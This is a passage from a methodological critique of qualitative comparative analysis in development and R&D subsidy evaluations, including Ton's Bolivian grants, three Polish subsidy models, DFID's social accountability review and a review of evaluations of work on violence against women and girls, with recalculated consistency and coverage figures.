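| Organisation | Strength reversed | Sales | Scale | Sourcing | Membership in row 9 | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APROQUIRC | 0.86 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.86 | improved |
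| ARAO | 1 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | improved |
| AAAT | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | not improved |
| Seven others, together | | | | | 0.21 | not improved |

The remaining sixteen have no membership in the row. Consistency with success is therefore:

`(0.86 + 0.66) ÷ (0.86 + 0.66 + 0.23 + 0.21) = 1.52 ÷ 1.96 = 0.78`

This passes Ton's threshold of 0.75 but would fail one of 0.80. ARAO's place in the row is also doubtful. Ton names it as the crossover case for large scale, which should give it a score of 0.50, while his data table has 0.66. At 0.50 it would belong to no row, leaving APROQUIRC alone. The evidence on APROQUIRC is thin as well, since the thesis attributes most of its sales growth after 2007 to prices and other market changes. Ton himself calls the configuration an unlikely predictor of success. (How easily two successes could share a row by luck is a matter for the tests on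 random data.)

All five successes bought from their members, so sourcing from members passed the test for a necessary condition, with a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. This result is almost true by definition, because the outcome is market access for *members'* products, and an organisation that buys its materials on the open market has no members' products to sell. ASAFOP, for instance, used its grant for bakery equipment and stayed in business, but baked with ingredients from the local market. All five successes were also above the crossover for large scale, but two were only just above it, which lowered the condition's consistency to 0.84, below the 0.9 that Ton required.

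The failures fell into clearer patterns. Ton's parsimonious solution has three:

| Pattern | Failed | Succeeded | Consistency with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sourcing from members | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Small scale | 10 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Strong organisation and strong sales | 6 | 1 | 0.82 |

Because 21 of the 26 grants failed on this outcome, even an irrelevant condition would have an expected consistency of 0.81 with failure. The threshold of 0.75 is below that, and the third pattern barely exceeds it. The evidence for small scale is stronger. If the five successes had been distributed at random among the organisations, the chance that none of the ten small ones succeeded would be about 7%.

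### Age, a condition added afterwards

Ton was surprised that organisations in the third pattern, which were well run and already selling well, had done so badly with a grant. Aid agencies had supported many of them for a long time, and he wondered whether this "easy money" had led them to take a small grant less seriously. He therefore added age as a fifth condition, with a crossover of 15 years.

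The pattern then changed from strong organisations with strong sales to strong organisations that were old. All six strong, old organisations failed to improve market access, and consistency rose from 0.82 to 0.89. The new pattern also remained under a stricter threshold of 0.80 for truth table rows, while the old one disappeared.

Adding age only partly resolved the contradiction in row 1, where ADAPICRUZ, a honey processor, had succeeded and five similar organisations had failed. Ton writes that it resolved the contradiction, but in his data table ADAPICRUZ was 14 years old and CIAPEC, a coffee exporter that failed, was five. Both count as young, so they still share a row despite their different outcomes. The new pattern fits better partly because it leaves out both organisations.

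Ton chose age after seeing the results, which carries the same risk as adding a condition to the invented portfolio. He lists sector, location, legal form and the share of women as other differences between the organisations, and any of these might have separated ADAPICRUZ from some of the others. Adding age also doubled the table to 32 rows, only 14 of which contain organisations, and split ARAO from APROQUIRC. If six organisations were picked at random from the 26, all six would be failures about one time in four. Ton warns of this risk in general terms and reports the order of his steps, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

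The case files offer a better explanation than age. For these organisations, $10,000 was too little:

- CECAOT, a quinoa exporter, repaired an optical sorting machine because a new one cost $40,000. The old one broke down again within about a year.
- COAINE, a coffee exporter, bought a roaster far too small for its plans and sold about $1,400 of processed coffee a year.
- CIAPEC's roasting equipment also had too little capacity, and developed technical problems after a year.
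- CELCCAR, another coffee exporter, passed its grant to a member cooperative for making fruit juice, again on too small a scale to reach a market.

All four could drop the new activity without much harm because their main business did not depend on it. Ton says the fifth failure in row 1, the quinoa organisation SOPPROQUI, also blamed undersized equipment, although he describes its main problem as equipment that never arrived and worked properly. He then checked the other 20 grantees and found only one more that blamed undersized equipment. CIAPEC's failure at the age of five also fits an explanation based on grant size better than one based on age. This explanation was also found after the event, but it came from what happened in each organisation, and a funder could test it by offering a few strong applicants larger grants.

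### The other two outcomes

Ten grants strengthened organisational capacities. Only rows 8 and 9 were consistent with success, and they differ in all four conditions, so minimisation could not shorten them. The patterns for failure were also scattered, and Ton found no plausible explanation in them. The outcome was hard to judge too. Fourteen of the 26 grantees scored lower for organisational strength in 2013 than in 2011, and ADAPICRUZ, which fell from 42 to 22, still counts as a success because the grant helped it upgrade.

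The grants did best on income for running costs, with twelve successes. Sourcing worked in the opposite direction for this outcome. Five of the six organisations that bought on the open market succeeded, compared with seven of the 20 that bought from members. Buying from members was a nearly consistent necessary condition for failure, with a consistency of 0.93 (13 of the 14 failures). Ton attributes this to two problems that a small bakery or soya business doesn't have: an organisation buying from its members has to bargain with them over prices and quality, and its new activity is usually tiny beside its existing trade.

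This was probably the most useful result for the fund. Managers who wanted to open markets to farmers had to support organisations that bought from farmers, while managers who wanted groups that could cover their own costs would have done better with organisations that did not.

### When the graders disagreed

Ton kept the grades that he and Flores gave before they discussed the cases, so his study contains real grading errors, whereas most tests of QCA have to simulate them. On market access, the two agreed on 20 of the 25 organisations they had both graded, or 80%. Because failures were so common, they would have agreed on 61.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (0.800 − 0.614) ÷ (1 − 0.614), or 0.48.

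| Outcome | Agreed at first | Kappa | Ton's grades that later changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | 20 of 25 | 0.48 | 3 of 26 |
| Organisational capacities | 18 of 25 | 0.41 | 5 of 26 |
| Income for running costs | 15 of 25 | 0.22 | 1 of 26 |

These figures are modest for two people who knew the organisations well. Some disagreements came from missing facts. For example, Ton had credited ORLIPA with better market access because it supplied the local school-meals programme, but the products it supplied were not the ones the grant had paid for.

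Ton then repeated the analysis with his own first grades, which he treated as the errors that a study with a single grader would have contained. The results for market access largely held. He had originally counted eight successes and later dropped three, and he reports that restoring any of the three would leave the patterns for failure much the same. That claim needs qualifying for ORLIPA, the only organisation in row 7. With Ton's first grade, the row's consistency with success rises from 0.22 to 0.76 (recalculated from his data table). If row 7 then counts as a success row, small scale no longer predicts failure by itself, but only together with organisational weakness.

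The results for **organisational capacities** did not hold up. Ton reports that with his first grades, no row was consistent with success and only three single-case rows were consistent with failure. The change is slightly smaller with the published yes-or-no grades. Row 8, which consists of ASAFOP, falls from 0.77 to 0.01, but row 9 still passes at 0.80. The difference may be because Ton first used fuzzy grades for some cases. One changed grade was enough to reverse a row, as in the invented portfolio.

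For **running costs**, Ton changed only one grade, and the results stayed the same. That is a weak test, because the main disagreement was with Flores, who had counted three successes to Ton's thirteen. They had understood the question differently, and eventually agreed that a grant which raised sales had also raised the capacity to pay expenses, which was close to Ton's reading. Five rows were consistent with success under the final grades, but four of them would have contained no successes under Flores's first grades. A funder reading only the final analysis would see consistencies of 0.92 to 1 for those five rows, with no sign that they depended on how the graders had defined success.

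### The check by regression

Ton also ran logistic regressions, which estimate how each feature changes the odds of success, and compared them with the QCA. The two methods mostly agreed. Large scale was associated with better market access, and sourcing with worse income for running costs. Age and organisational strength each lowered the estimated odds of better market access, but only the QCA identified their combination.

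The agreement between the two methods adds little, since both used the same 26 organisations and the same grades. Five predictors are also far too many for five successes. None of the odds ratios for market access was statistically significant, even at the lenient 0.10 level. Because no organisation outside the sourcing group had succeeded, the odds ratio for sourcing had no finite estimate, and one model reported a value above 10^21. The models classified 77% to 85% of the organisations correctly, compared with 81% for predicting failure every time, and identified at most one of the five successes.

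Ton recommends that a fund seeking to improve market access support younger organisations that buy from their members and are not too small. This contradicts the outside evaluator's advice to favour small groups. In his later article, Ton suggests that loans may suit the largest organisations better than grants, which is closer to the evaluator's view.

He also writes that the QCA helped guide the fund's redesign. But the changes he lists concern the vetting of proposals: a smaller committee that kept the most critical reviewers, a field visit before final approval, and more help with carrying out the plans. They respond more directly to another of his findings, that the committee's feasibility scores predicted whether grantees would make the planned investment, but not whether they would progress in organisation, production or marketing.

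## Polish research and development subsidies analysed three times

Ton revised his model after seeing the results, and had no further organisations on which to check the revision. In *The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy*, Krupnik, Szczucka and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of revision into a procedure they call consecutive QCA. They describe three QCAs of public subsidies to Polish companies for research and development (R&D), and how they used the problems in each to design the next. The rounds may use different cases, as long as they serve one research goal.

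The subsidies came from Poland's largest R&D support scheme for companies, run by the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), a government agency. The team studied two programmes within it. Measure 1.4 of the Innovative Economy programme had €447 million for the 2007–2014 budget period, and Measure 1.1.1 of the Smart Growth programme had €2.7 billion for 2015–2021. The first analysis covered the newer programme, and the other two covered the older one, whose projects had had time to finish.

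| | Model 1 | Model 2a | Model 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Smart Growth | Innovative Economy | Innovative Economy |
| Companies | 36 | 82 or 89 | 34 or 35 |
| Information | agency records | agency records | agency records and interviews |
| Conditions | 5, of which 2 remain in the result | 7 | 6, mostly merged from others |
| Possible configurations | 32 | 128 | 64 |
| Paths to success | 1 | 7 | 7 |
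| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The article gives two counts for each of the later models: 89 and 34 companies in the text, 82 and 35 beneath the diagrams.

### Income as the outcome

In all three models, a subsidy succeeded if the company earned income from the innovation the subsidy had funded. Krupnik and Koniewski use a stricter version in stylised examples loosely inspired by their own evaluations, where a company counts as a success if it reports any such income within two years of finishing the project, and as a failure otherwise. A rule like this is easy to apply to agency records, but it doesn't distinguish projects that earn income later from those that never do.

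Income is also a poor measure of what the subsidy changed. Ton asked whether each Bolivian organisation's result would have happened without the grant. The Polish outcome does not include this judgement, so a company counts as a success even if it would have developed and sold the same product with its own money.

This matters for a funder because the companies most likely to earn income may be the ones that need the subsidy least. NCBR (2018), an evaluation of Measure 1.1.1 and a sister measure, found that 43% of the microenterprises receiving money had spent nothing on R&D before, compared with 9% of the large companies. Of all recipients, 35% had spent more on R&D in the previous three years than they were contributing to the project, and some of these may have replaced their own spending with public money.

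The agency used other methods to estimate the overall effect. *Jak badać B+R* (Krok 2022), a set of slides from the agency's evaluation unit, reports that R&D spending in 2020 would have been lower by 0.11% of Polish GDP without NCBR's support. The slides also list QCA as a new method for finding which groups of factors raise the chance of R&D success.

### Model 1 and the projects that had not finished

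Model 1 has a single path. Companies succeeded if they were larger than microenterprises (the EU's smallest size class, with fewer than ten staff) and had already earned income from new products.

The scores allow a rough reconstruction. If all the sets were crisp, only one set of counts fits a consistency of 0.75, a coverage of 0.83 and a total of 36 companies:

| | Succeeded | Did not succeed |
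|---|---|---|
| Larger and experienced | 15 | 5 |
| All others | 3 | 13 |

This is a strong pattern. If the 18 successes had fallen at random, a combination chosen in advance would have done this well about once in a thousand tries. The team did not choose it in advance, but taking one or two of five yes-or-no conditions and joining them with "and" gives only 50 combinations, so searching all of them would produce such a result by luck at most about 5% of the time.

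It also agreed with many earlier studies of R&D subsidies, which had found that companies with a head start benefit most. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. A funder that stopped there could have concluded that it should support larger, experienced companies.

Interviews after the analysis revealed the problem. The team had included companies that *started* their projects three years earlier, and many of them had not yet had time to sell anything, although they probably would soon. NCBR examined 109 projects due to finish by mid-2018 and found that none had finished. By their original schedules they should have been 90% complete, but on average they had made only 14% of their planned financial progress (median 6%). Some delays came from failed experiments that companies had to repeat, and others from procurement rules and the agency's own slow approval of payments, reports and contract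 changes.

In their applications, companies typically forecast that even a finished project would not repay the research investment from operating income until about the fifth year of sales.

Delays probably did not affect all companies equally, so they may have skewed the results as well as adding noise. When the agency held up a payment, a large company could carry on with its own money. For 65% of the microenterprises, the project cost more than the company's annual revenue, so a late payment could stop the work. Model 1 may partly show which companies finish first rather than which ones eventually succeed. The article doesn't test this explanation, but unequal delays would produce the same pattern. Measures of consistency and coverage could not reveal the problem, because both assume the outcome scores are correct.

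The agency drew a similar lesson in its later evaluation plan, *Formularz informacji uzupełniających do celów zgłoszenia planu oceny*, which describes an earlier evaluation that used QCA, probably the one behind Model 1. That evaluation came too early to meet all its aims and turned into a mid-term study. Krupnik and colleagues concluded that they should measure income at least three years after a project ends.

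The interviews also pointed to conditions that Model 1 lacked: how important the project was to the company, how well the company knew its target market, and whether that market had been disrupted. The model also did not explain why some inexperienced microenterprises had succeeded.

### Model 2a and the limits of agency records

For the second study, the team turned to companies in the older programme that had *finished* their projects three years earlier. This dealt with the timing problem. They also reviewed 69 papers on the effects of R&D subsidies, drew up a long list of possible conditions, and chose seven that they could score from applications and monitoring reports:

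- the company was large;
- it had been on the market for at least five years;
- it had experience of introducing innovations;
- it used a subcontractor in the project;
- the technology was already past its earliest stages (above level 3 on the usual nine-level scale of readiness);
- the company already sold similar products;
- the solution already existed on the market.

Seven conditions make 128 possible configurations, so 89 companies leave at least 39 of them empty. The result had seven paths. In some, companies had the advantages identified in Model 1, while in others they succeeded without those advantages.

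Consistency rose to 0.90, but coverage fell to 0.49, so the paths accounted for only about half of the successes. The team attributes the drop in coverage to a rule that a configuration had to contain at least two companies. The rule is a sensible precaution against basing a path on one lucky company, but the drop shows that the companies were spread thinly across configurations.

The bigger difficulty was that nobody could say what the paths meant. Having a subcontractor seemed to matter, but the records didn't show what the subcontractor had contributed. Having one could have been a proxy for another condition missing from the data. The team could not find names for the seven groups of companies, and they admit that it is hard to argue convincingly that Model 2a was better than Model 1.

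### Model 2b and its macroconditions

The team then asked every company in Model 2a for an interview, and 34 agreed. The interviews supplied the missing detail about cooperation, strategy and markets, but they also brought the number of conditions to 13. Thirteen yes-or-no conditions make 8,192 possible configurations, far too many to analyse with 34 companies.

Their answer was to merge related conditions into macroconditions. A macrocondition is a new condition whose score follows from the scores of its parts, by a fixed formula. The five formulas are:

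| Macrocondition | Formula | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to resources and knowledge (RES) | `(AUT + BIG)*INF` | linked to another enterprise (AUT); large company (BIG); informal cooperation with an R&D unit before the project (INF) |
| Strategic orientation (STR) | `STR2*REV` | project strategically important (STR2); revenue from it strategically important (REV) |
| Experience in R&D (EXP) | `IMP*COM*USU` | experience of R&D projects (IMP), of commercialising R&D (COM) and of similar projects (USU) |
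| Formal cooperation (FORM) | `SUB + FCOM` | public R&D unit as subcontractor (SUB); other companies involved in commercialisation (FCOM) |
| Expanding existing business (BAU) | `SIM*CAN` | similar products (SIM); same sales channels (CAN) |

The sixth condition, the absence of radical changes in the market (CON), stayed as it was. Under the first formula, a large company counts as having access to resources and knowledge if it had worked informally with scientists, but not otherwise. A small independent company does not count, even if its contacts with scientists are excellent.

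Merging conditions into macroconditions cut the table from 8,192 rows to 64, but the analysis no longer captures differences within each macrocondition. A company counts as experienced only if it has all three kinds of experience, so a company with two kinds gets the same score as one with none. This affects one of the study's main findings, that formal cooperation can replace experience, because some of the "inexperienced" companies that succeeded through cooperation may have had considerable experience.

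In the text, the team describes strategic orientation as the importance of the project *or* of its revenue, but the formula requires both. A company for which only the project was important would therefore be in the set under the description but not under the formula.

Even with the 12 merged conditions sorted into the same five groups, an analyst who uses each condition once and joins them only with "and" and "or" can build the macroconditions in 512 ways. Most of these would make little sense, and the team chose theirs from knowledge of the companies. But the final scores don't show how many of the alternatives would have done equally well.

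The team also divided the six conditions by their supposed role. It treated access to resources and knowledge, strategic orientation and expansion of existing business as causal triggers, and experience, formal cooperation and a stable market as auxiliary conditions. Experience had been one of the two conditions in Model 1, but the team now classed it as auxiliary because of what the companies said in interviews.

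The seven paths fell into two groups, and this time the team could name them. "Motivated learners" lacked experience and made up for it by cooperating formally with partners and learning from them. "Pragmatic entrepreneurs" relied on existing clients and experience with comparable products, and were usually already familiar with R&D. The team could now explain the puzzling subcontractor in Model 2a as one form of the cooperation that inexperienced companies needed.

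### Better knowledge or a closer fit

Judged by its scores, Model 2b is easily the best of the three, with a consistency of 0.96 and every success covered. The scores are weak evidence, though. Sixty-four configurations for 35 companies leave at least 29 rows empty, and many of the others probably hold one company each. In the extreme case, with crisp sets and every company in a row of its own, the complex solution would fit perfectly whatever had caused the successes. (How many conditions a given number of cases can support is a question for the tests on random data.)

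A high success rate made a good fit even easier. If the sets were crisp, a consistency of 0.96 with full coverage means that between 22 and 27 of the 35 companies succeeded, and that only one failed company fitted any of the paths. A configuration unrelated to success would have an expected consistency of 0.63 to 0.77. Unless the seven paths overlap, each covers an average of three to four successful companies.

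Krupnik and colleagues acknowledge that many alternative models could have explained the outcome with satisfactory scores, and say they chose among them using theory and their familiarity with the cases. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it means the chosen model's fit can't also serve as independent support for the theory.

The interviews could also have biased the results. Only about 38% of the companies agreed to one, and companies whose subsidised projects had produced nothing had less reason to talk. The interviews took place years after the projects had ended, when the companies knew how they had turned out. Managers may therefore remember a project as more strategically important if its product sold well than if it failed. The importance of *revenue* from the project is especially close to the outcome, which is whether the project earned any revenue. The team meant prospective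 revenue when it first identified this condition, but an interview held years later is a poor way to find out what a company expected.

They give reasons besides the scores for repeating a QCA, but advise commissioners to weigh the extra time, money and data beforehand. An early round can be exploratory, and its failures show what to measure next. A large sample with limited data can precede a smaller one with better data. Stakeholders who see the first result may point out that a threshold is wrong, and a later round can test the model on different cases.

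The first two rounds support this. Without Model 1 and the interviews after it, the team might have kept measuring income too early. The successful microenterprises without experience also showed that the Matthew effect was not the only route to success. Both findings came from examining companies that a model did not explain, and neither depends on the exact formula for Model 2b.

However, none of the rounds tested an earlier model. Between Models 1 and 2a, the programme, the companies, the timing of the outcome and most of the conditions changed. Model 2b covered a subset of the companies in 2a, and the conditions changed again. Krupnik and colleagues describe a trade-off between flexibility, which lets each round use the best available measures, and coherence, which keeps the measures fixed so that results are comparable. They recommend coherence for robustness checks, but all three of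 their own rounds were flexible. They note that when two rounds produce different results, the cause could be a fragile first model, a different context or a different calibration, and that evaluators have no clear guidelines for telling these apart.

*Unpacking the “black box” of innovation subsidies*, the project outline published by the Polish National Science Centre (NCN), describes five planned stages for the research behind the article. The third develops a causal mechanism from one subsidy programme, and the fourth checks it on a second, using process tracing (close study of how events unfolded within individual cases) alongside QCA. The article reports no such check of Model 2b, and ends with the hope that others will evaluate the model on different R&D subsidies.

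Model 2b could first be tested on the 36 companies in Model 1, once enough time had passed since their projects ended. An evaluator would fix the model's formulas, thresholds and seven paths in advance, interview the companies, and score the conditions without knowing which companies had earned income. If the companies that fit a path succeeded much more often than the rest, the model would have predicted outcomes it had not been built to fit. A failure would be harder to interpret, because formal cooperation with universities may not have meant the same thing in both programmes. According to NCBR, the newer programme let companies hire a university as a subcontractor and control its budget.

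## Three reviews of large aid portfolios

Ton studied 26 organisations and the Polish team studied at most 89 companies, so both could ask every one for an interview. A large funder may have hundreds of projects that it knows only from their files, so it has to choose which ones to analyse before comparing them. Three evaluations of aid portfolios made this choice in different ways.

The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) commissioned two of the three reviews. One, *Macro Evaluation of DFID’s Policy Frame for Empowerment and Accountability* (2016), covered projects that help citizens hold officials to account for services such as clinics, schools and water. Development agencies call this social accountability. The consultancy Itad did the work through the e-Pact consortium. The other looked at evaluations of work on violence against women and girls. The third review covered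 small community projects supported by the US Peace Corps.

### From 2,379 projects to 50

DFID had 2,379 projects in its wider portfolio on empowerment and accountability. Itad's team screened those approved since 2011 and running in DFID's priority countries, and found 180 that dealt with social accountability. The team then dropped 130 of them in two rounds because their documents were too weak.

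| Projects left | What the documents had to contain |
|---|---|
| 180 | work on social accountability |
| 84 | openness about methods, more than one source for claims, and some account of what the project contributed to its results |
| 50 | enough evidence on whether and how the project improved services |

e-Pact argues that the 50 are as close to a random sample as was possible, because the team kept every project with good enough data. But keeping every well-documented project doesn't make those projects typical of the rest. A technical note in the evaluation's annexes concedes an "unavoidable bias" towards them.

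The team compared the 84 selected projects, rather than the final 50, with all 180. The two groups had a similar spread of regions and similar DFID ratings, although 71% of the projects in each group had no rating. The selected projects tended to be older and larger. Of these, 74% had end dates by 2015, compared with 59% of all 180, and 61% had budgets of at least £20 million, compared with 52%.

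The second cut is more worrying because it kept only projects with evidence that they had contributed to better services, which projects that achieved nothing are less likely to have. In one of the later tests, 39 of 41 projects had improved local services. Social accountability may nearly always work locally, or the projects where it failed may have been less well documented. The dataset can't show which explanation is right, because nobody scored the 130 excluded projects.

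### Scores and hypotheses

The team scored each project on 24 yes-or-no conditions. Six described the country, nine described what the project did, and the other nine were intermediate or final outcomes. Each condition had a rubric, a written rule for scoring it. For example, a project scored 1 for socially inclusive platforms if the local meetings it supported between citizens and officials had a rule such as a gender quota. It scored 1 for local services if, on the balance of the reported evidence, it had contributed to better quality, access or relevance. The local services rubric set no minimum improvement, which may be another reason almost every project scored 1.

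A second researcher checked every score, but the team still found it easier to judge what a project had done than what it had achieved. The team scored the country conditions using international indices with a single cut-off. A country had a strong "social contract" between state and citizens if it scored above 0.5 on an index of the environment for civil society. e-Pact later concluded that yes-or-no scores for whole countries were mostly too crude to be useful.

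Where the documents had too little information, the team left the score blank instead of assuming that the condition was absent. This was safer because missing information is not evidence of failure. It left 104 of the 1,200 scores blank, including 67 for country conditions. One country condition, the capacity of civil society, has a score for only 13 of the 50 projects.

A project with a blank score for a condition is excluded from every test that uses that condition, so each test ran on a different subset of the 50. The gaps also ruled out the minimisation procedure used on the twelve invented grants. Itad's team therefore calculated consistency and coverage for combinations it had already named in hypotheses, rather than searching for configurations.

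The team tested 17 hypotheses, which DFID had approved before the analysis. The wording of each hypothesis determined the test. If it said that an outcome occurs "only when" a combination is present, the combination needed a consistency of at least 0.9 as a necessary condition. If it said that a combination "results in" the outcome, the combination needed a consistency of at least 0.9 as a sufficient condition. If it said only that a combination was "more likely" to work or worked "best", the combination had to perform better than the alternatives. The team called a sufficiency result ambivalent when more than 90% of the projects in the test had succeeded, because there were too few failures to learn from.

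### What the tests found

After seeing the results, the team and DFID chose seven of the 17 hypotheses for closer study, partly because those seven showed strong associations. The main report therefore presents a favourable selection. In the table, formal engagement means taking part in official forums such as clinic committees, and informal engagement means acting outside them. The last hypothesis has two rows, one for each kind of country.

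| Hypothesis | Projects | Consistency | Coverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services improve at scale only when a project supports policy change and feeds evidence upwards | 45 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/24 = 0.29 | rejected |
| Formal plus informal engagement is more likely to improve local services | 41 | 21/21 = 1 | 21/39 = 0.54 | ambivalent |
| Formal plus informal engagement is more likely to improve services at scale | 39 | 8/21 = 0.38 | 8/11 = 0.73 | rejected |
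| Awareness raising plus inclusive platforms improves services for marginalised groups | 40 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/28 = 0.68 | confirmed |
| Inclusive platforms plus participation by marginalised groups improves services for them | 41 | 19/21 = 0.90 | 19/29 = 0.66 | confirmed |
| With a weak social contract, media oversight plus informal action works best to make local officials responsive | 19 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/15 = 0.53 | confirmed |
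| With a strong social contract, awareness raising plus citizen monitoring increases formal engagement | 8 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | ambivalent |
| With a weak social contract, awareness raising plus citizen monitoring increases formal engagement | 20 | 15/17 = 0.88 | 15/18 = 0.83 | rejected |

The first row shows a test of necessity, and the others show tests of sufficiency. The coverage figures here for the two hypotheses about marginalised groups are recalculated from the published counts. e-Pact reports 0.71 and 0.72 because it counted failed projects among the successes covered.

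The clearest pattern is visible without QCA. Projects improved local services in 39 of 41 cases, but improved them at scale, meaning beyond the project area, in only 11 of 39. This fits what Jonathan Fox, a critic of small local schemes, calls the accountability trap, in which gains stay local and don't last. Giving evidence to higher levels of government didn't seem to help projects succeed at scale. Nine of the 12 that succeeded had done so (75%), about the same share as among all projects (33 of 45, or 73%).

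Inclusive platforms have the strongest evidence of any factor the team tested. Services for marginalised groups improved in 19 of the 21 projects with inclusive platforms and in 9 of the 19 without. If the 28 improvements had been spread at random across the 40 projects, a result at least this strong would have occurred about four times in a thousand.

The annexes list the 17 hypotheses twice, and the list of hypotheses to be tested has nearly the opposite version of this one, that no combination of methods improves services for marginalised groups. e-Pact doesn't explain when or why it changed. If the team chose awareness raising and inclusive platforms after looking at the data, the result is less impressive, but a search through all nine project methods and all 36 pairs would still find something as good as 19 out of 20 by luck at most about 3% of the time.

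e-Pact also concludes that inclusive platforms are sufficient by themselves. This is true only in the looser of the two senses that Befani distinguishes. All 19 successful projects with platforms had raised awareness too. Just one project had platforms without awareness raising, and it failed.

**Formal engagement** was the team's main finding on services at scale. All 11 successes had it, so it passed as a necessary condition. But 35 of the 39 projects had it, so even if the successes had been distributed at random, there would have been a one in four chance that all 11 had it. e-Pact nevertheless reports the finding as significant at "99+%". Its significance figures are consistent with a comparison to coin tosses. It gives 97% for six successes out of six, and six tosses come up all heads or all tails 3% of the time. The comparison should instead be with the success rate of the projects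 in the test. In the six-out-of-six test, all eight projects had succeeded, so any six of them would have scored the same.

The same problem affects **awareness raising** in countries with a weak social contract. e-Pact finds that it is not sufficient for formal engagement but accepts it as necessary, because 17 of the 18 successful projects had it. Both failures also had it. The 20 projects can't show what happens without awareness raising, because only one lacked it, and that one succeeded. Yet e-Pact concludes that improving citizens' knowledge of their entitlements is the best way to increase formal engagement.

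These verdicts also depend on very small differences. In this test, awareness raising by itself fails the threshold with a consistency of 17/19 (0.895), while inclusive platforms pass with 19/21 (0.905).

The result for **media oversight and informal action** is harder to believe. Officials became more responsive in all eight projects that had both, but also in all four that had neither. Neither of the two projects with only media oversight succeeded, and three of the five with only informal action did. Taken literally, the result implies that a project should use both methods or neither. e-Pact counts the hypothesis as confirmed because having both covers more of the successes than having neither, but this is a weak test because a combination found in more projects will usually cover more successes.

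### Reading thirteen projects closely

Itad's team then did what it called narrative analysis, examining 13 projects in detail through project documents and interviews with 20 people who knew the projects. For each hypothesis, it looked for both successful and failed projects that had the combination.

The team chose among the projects by Hamming distance, the number of the 24 conditions on which two projects have different scores. It picked the most typical project in each group, the one closest to all the others, and often the least typical one too. An explanation that holds for both is more likely to hold for the projects between them. Choosing by distance also kept the team from simply picking the best stories.

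The close reading changed the picture more than the scores did:

- **Kenya, devolution of government.** This project had supported policy change and fed evidence upwards, but services had not improved at scale. The team found that it simply hadn't had enough time, and would probably succeed later. Krupnik and colleagues had the same problem with their first Polish model.
- **Mozambique, community land rights.** The team had selected this project as a success at scale. After reading the file, it reclassified it as a failure. The project had secured some 300,000 land titles at its own sites, but there was no money to extend the service.
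- **Nigeria and South Africa, health services.** Both projects had inclusive platforms, and services for women and children improved. But the team traced many of the improvements to other parts of the projects, such as training health workers. In South Africa, DFID's own review found the evidence too weak to say whether the work with citizens had affected demand for services.
- **Kenya, civic education and participation.** This project had inclusive platforms and reached millions of people with information, but services for marginalised groups did not improve. Unlike the two health projects, it did nothing directly to improve the services themselves.

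The health projects could also explain the strongest QCA result. Women and children counted as marginalised groups, so a maternal health project that worked at all would almost automatically improve services for them. If such projects also tended to have committees with gender quotas, platforms would be associated with success even if the committees achieved nothing. e-Pact notes that health projects naturally focus on women and children, but did not test health as a separate condition. However, it reports that 20 of 33 successful projects had no targeted support for services, so this explanation can't account for all of them.

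A project in Rwanda shows how much one score can matter. The team scored only two projects in countries with a weak social contract as failing to increase formal engagement, and this was one of them. Yet the case study describes formal engagement as the project's main achievement. Citizens graded local services on scorecards and discussed the results with officials. The officials then reduced the number of days of voluntary community work and dealt with a leader who had given cows meant for poor families to his friends.

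The team may have had a reason for the score, since the rubric requires engagement that is "sustained and effective". But if the score were 1, consistency would rise from 17/19 to 18/19, or 0.95, for awareness raising, and from 15/17 to 16/17, or 0.94, for awareness raising plus monitoring. The rejected hypothesis would then pass the threshold. It would also become ambivalent under the team's rule, because 19 of the 20 projects would have succeeded.

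The team corrected some scores after the case studies and ran the tests again. e-Pact presents this as a substitute for a planned sensitivity analysis, arguing that the 24 changes were largely random and most of the findings stayed the same. A comparison of the two published datasets doesn't support this. The changes are in only seven of the 50 rows, and at least six of those belong to the 13 projects the team had read closely. In one of the seven, the team replaced a duplicate entry with the Kenyan devolution project. The other 43 rows didn't change, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors in them. Since closer reading led to corrections for so many of the 13 projects, it would probably have led to corrections for some of the others.

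e-Pact treats its narrative findings as illustrations only and doesn't base recommendations on them. That is cautious about generalising from 13 projects. But the narratives were also the only check on whether the scores and the causal claims were right, and several of them cast doubt on the QCA results that the recommendations do rely on.

### Eight paths from 39 evaluations

Raab and Stuppert (2014), in *Review of evaluation approaches and methods*, studied evaluation reports instead of projects, with each evaluation as one case. They asked what makes an evaluation of work on violence against women and girls effective, meaning that it influences the programme, wider policy or other professionals.

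Raab and Stuppert found 140 evaluations and kept the 74 that met their criteria, such as a full report in English completed between 2008 and 2012. Few of these reports described the evaluation's circumstances or budget, and none could cover the influence it later had, so they surveyed the people involved. They contacted 212 people and got answers from 70%, but kept an evaluation only if both an evaluator and someone from the organisation running the project had replied. That left 39 evaluations, of which 28 were effective.

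The survey supplied facts that the files lacked, but it introduced a different selection effect. People are probably more willing to answer questions about an evaluation that mattered to them, and easier to trace if the project is still running. The 39 resembled the 74 in theme and context, but nobody knows whether they were similarly effective, because the survey was the main source of information on effectiveness.

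There were seven conditions:

- a favourable context, with a stable setting, a fairly simple task and a strong mandate for the evaluators;
- strong use of qualitative methods;
- strong use of quantitative methods;
- compelling evidence;
- sensitivity to gender and to the risks of research on violence;
- participation by funders, staff or beneficiaries in designing the evaluation and interpreting its data;
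- good communication of the findings.

The 39 evaluations occupy 23 of the 128 possible configurations, an average of fewer than two each. In the first analysis, some configurations contained both effective and ineffective evaluations, so Raab and Stuppert re-examined the data and redefined the conditions to remove these contradictions. The resulting intermediate solution had eight paths.

Each path's coverage is reported as a percentage of the effective evaluations. Converting these percentages into counts shows how unequal the paths are. The last column gives the chance that the same number of evaluations, picked at random from the 39, would all be effective.

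| Path | What the evaluation had | Effective evaluations | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | qualitative methods, participation, sensitivity | 15 | 0.1% |
| 2 | quantitative methods, participation, sensitivity | 6 | 12% |
| 3 | mainly qualitative methods, participation, good communication | 5 | 17% |
| 4 | both kinds of method, compelling evidence, sensitivity | 3 | 36% |
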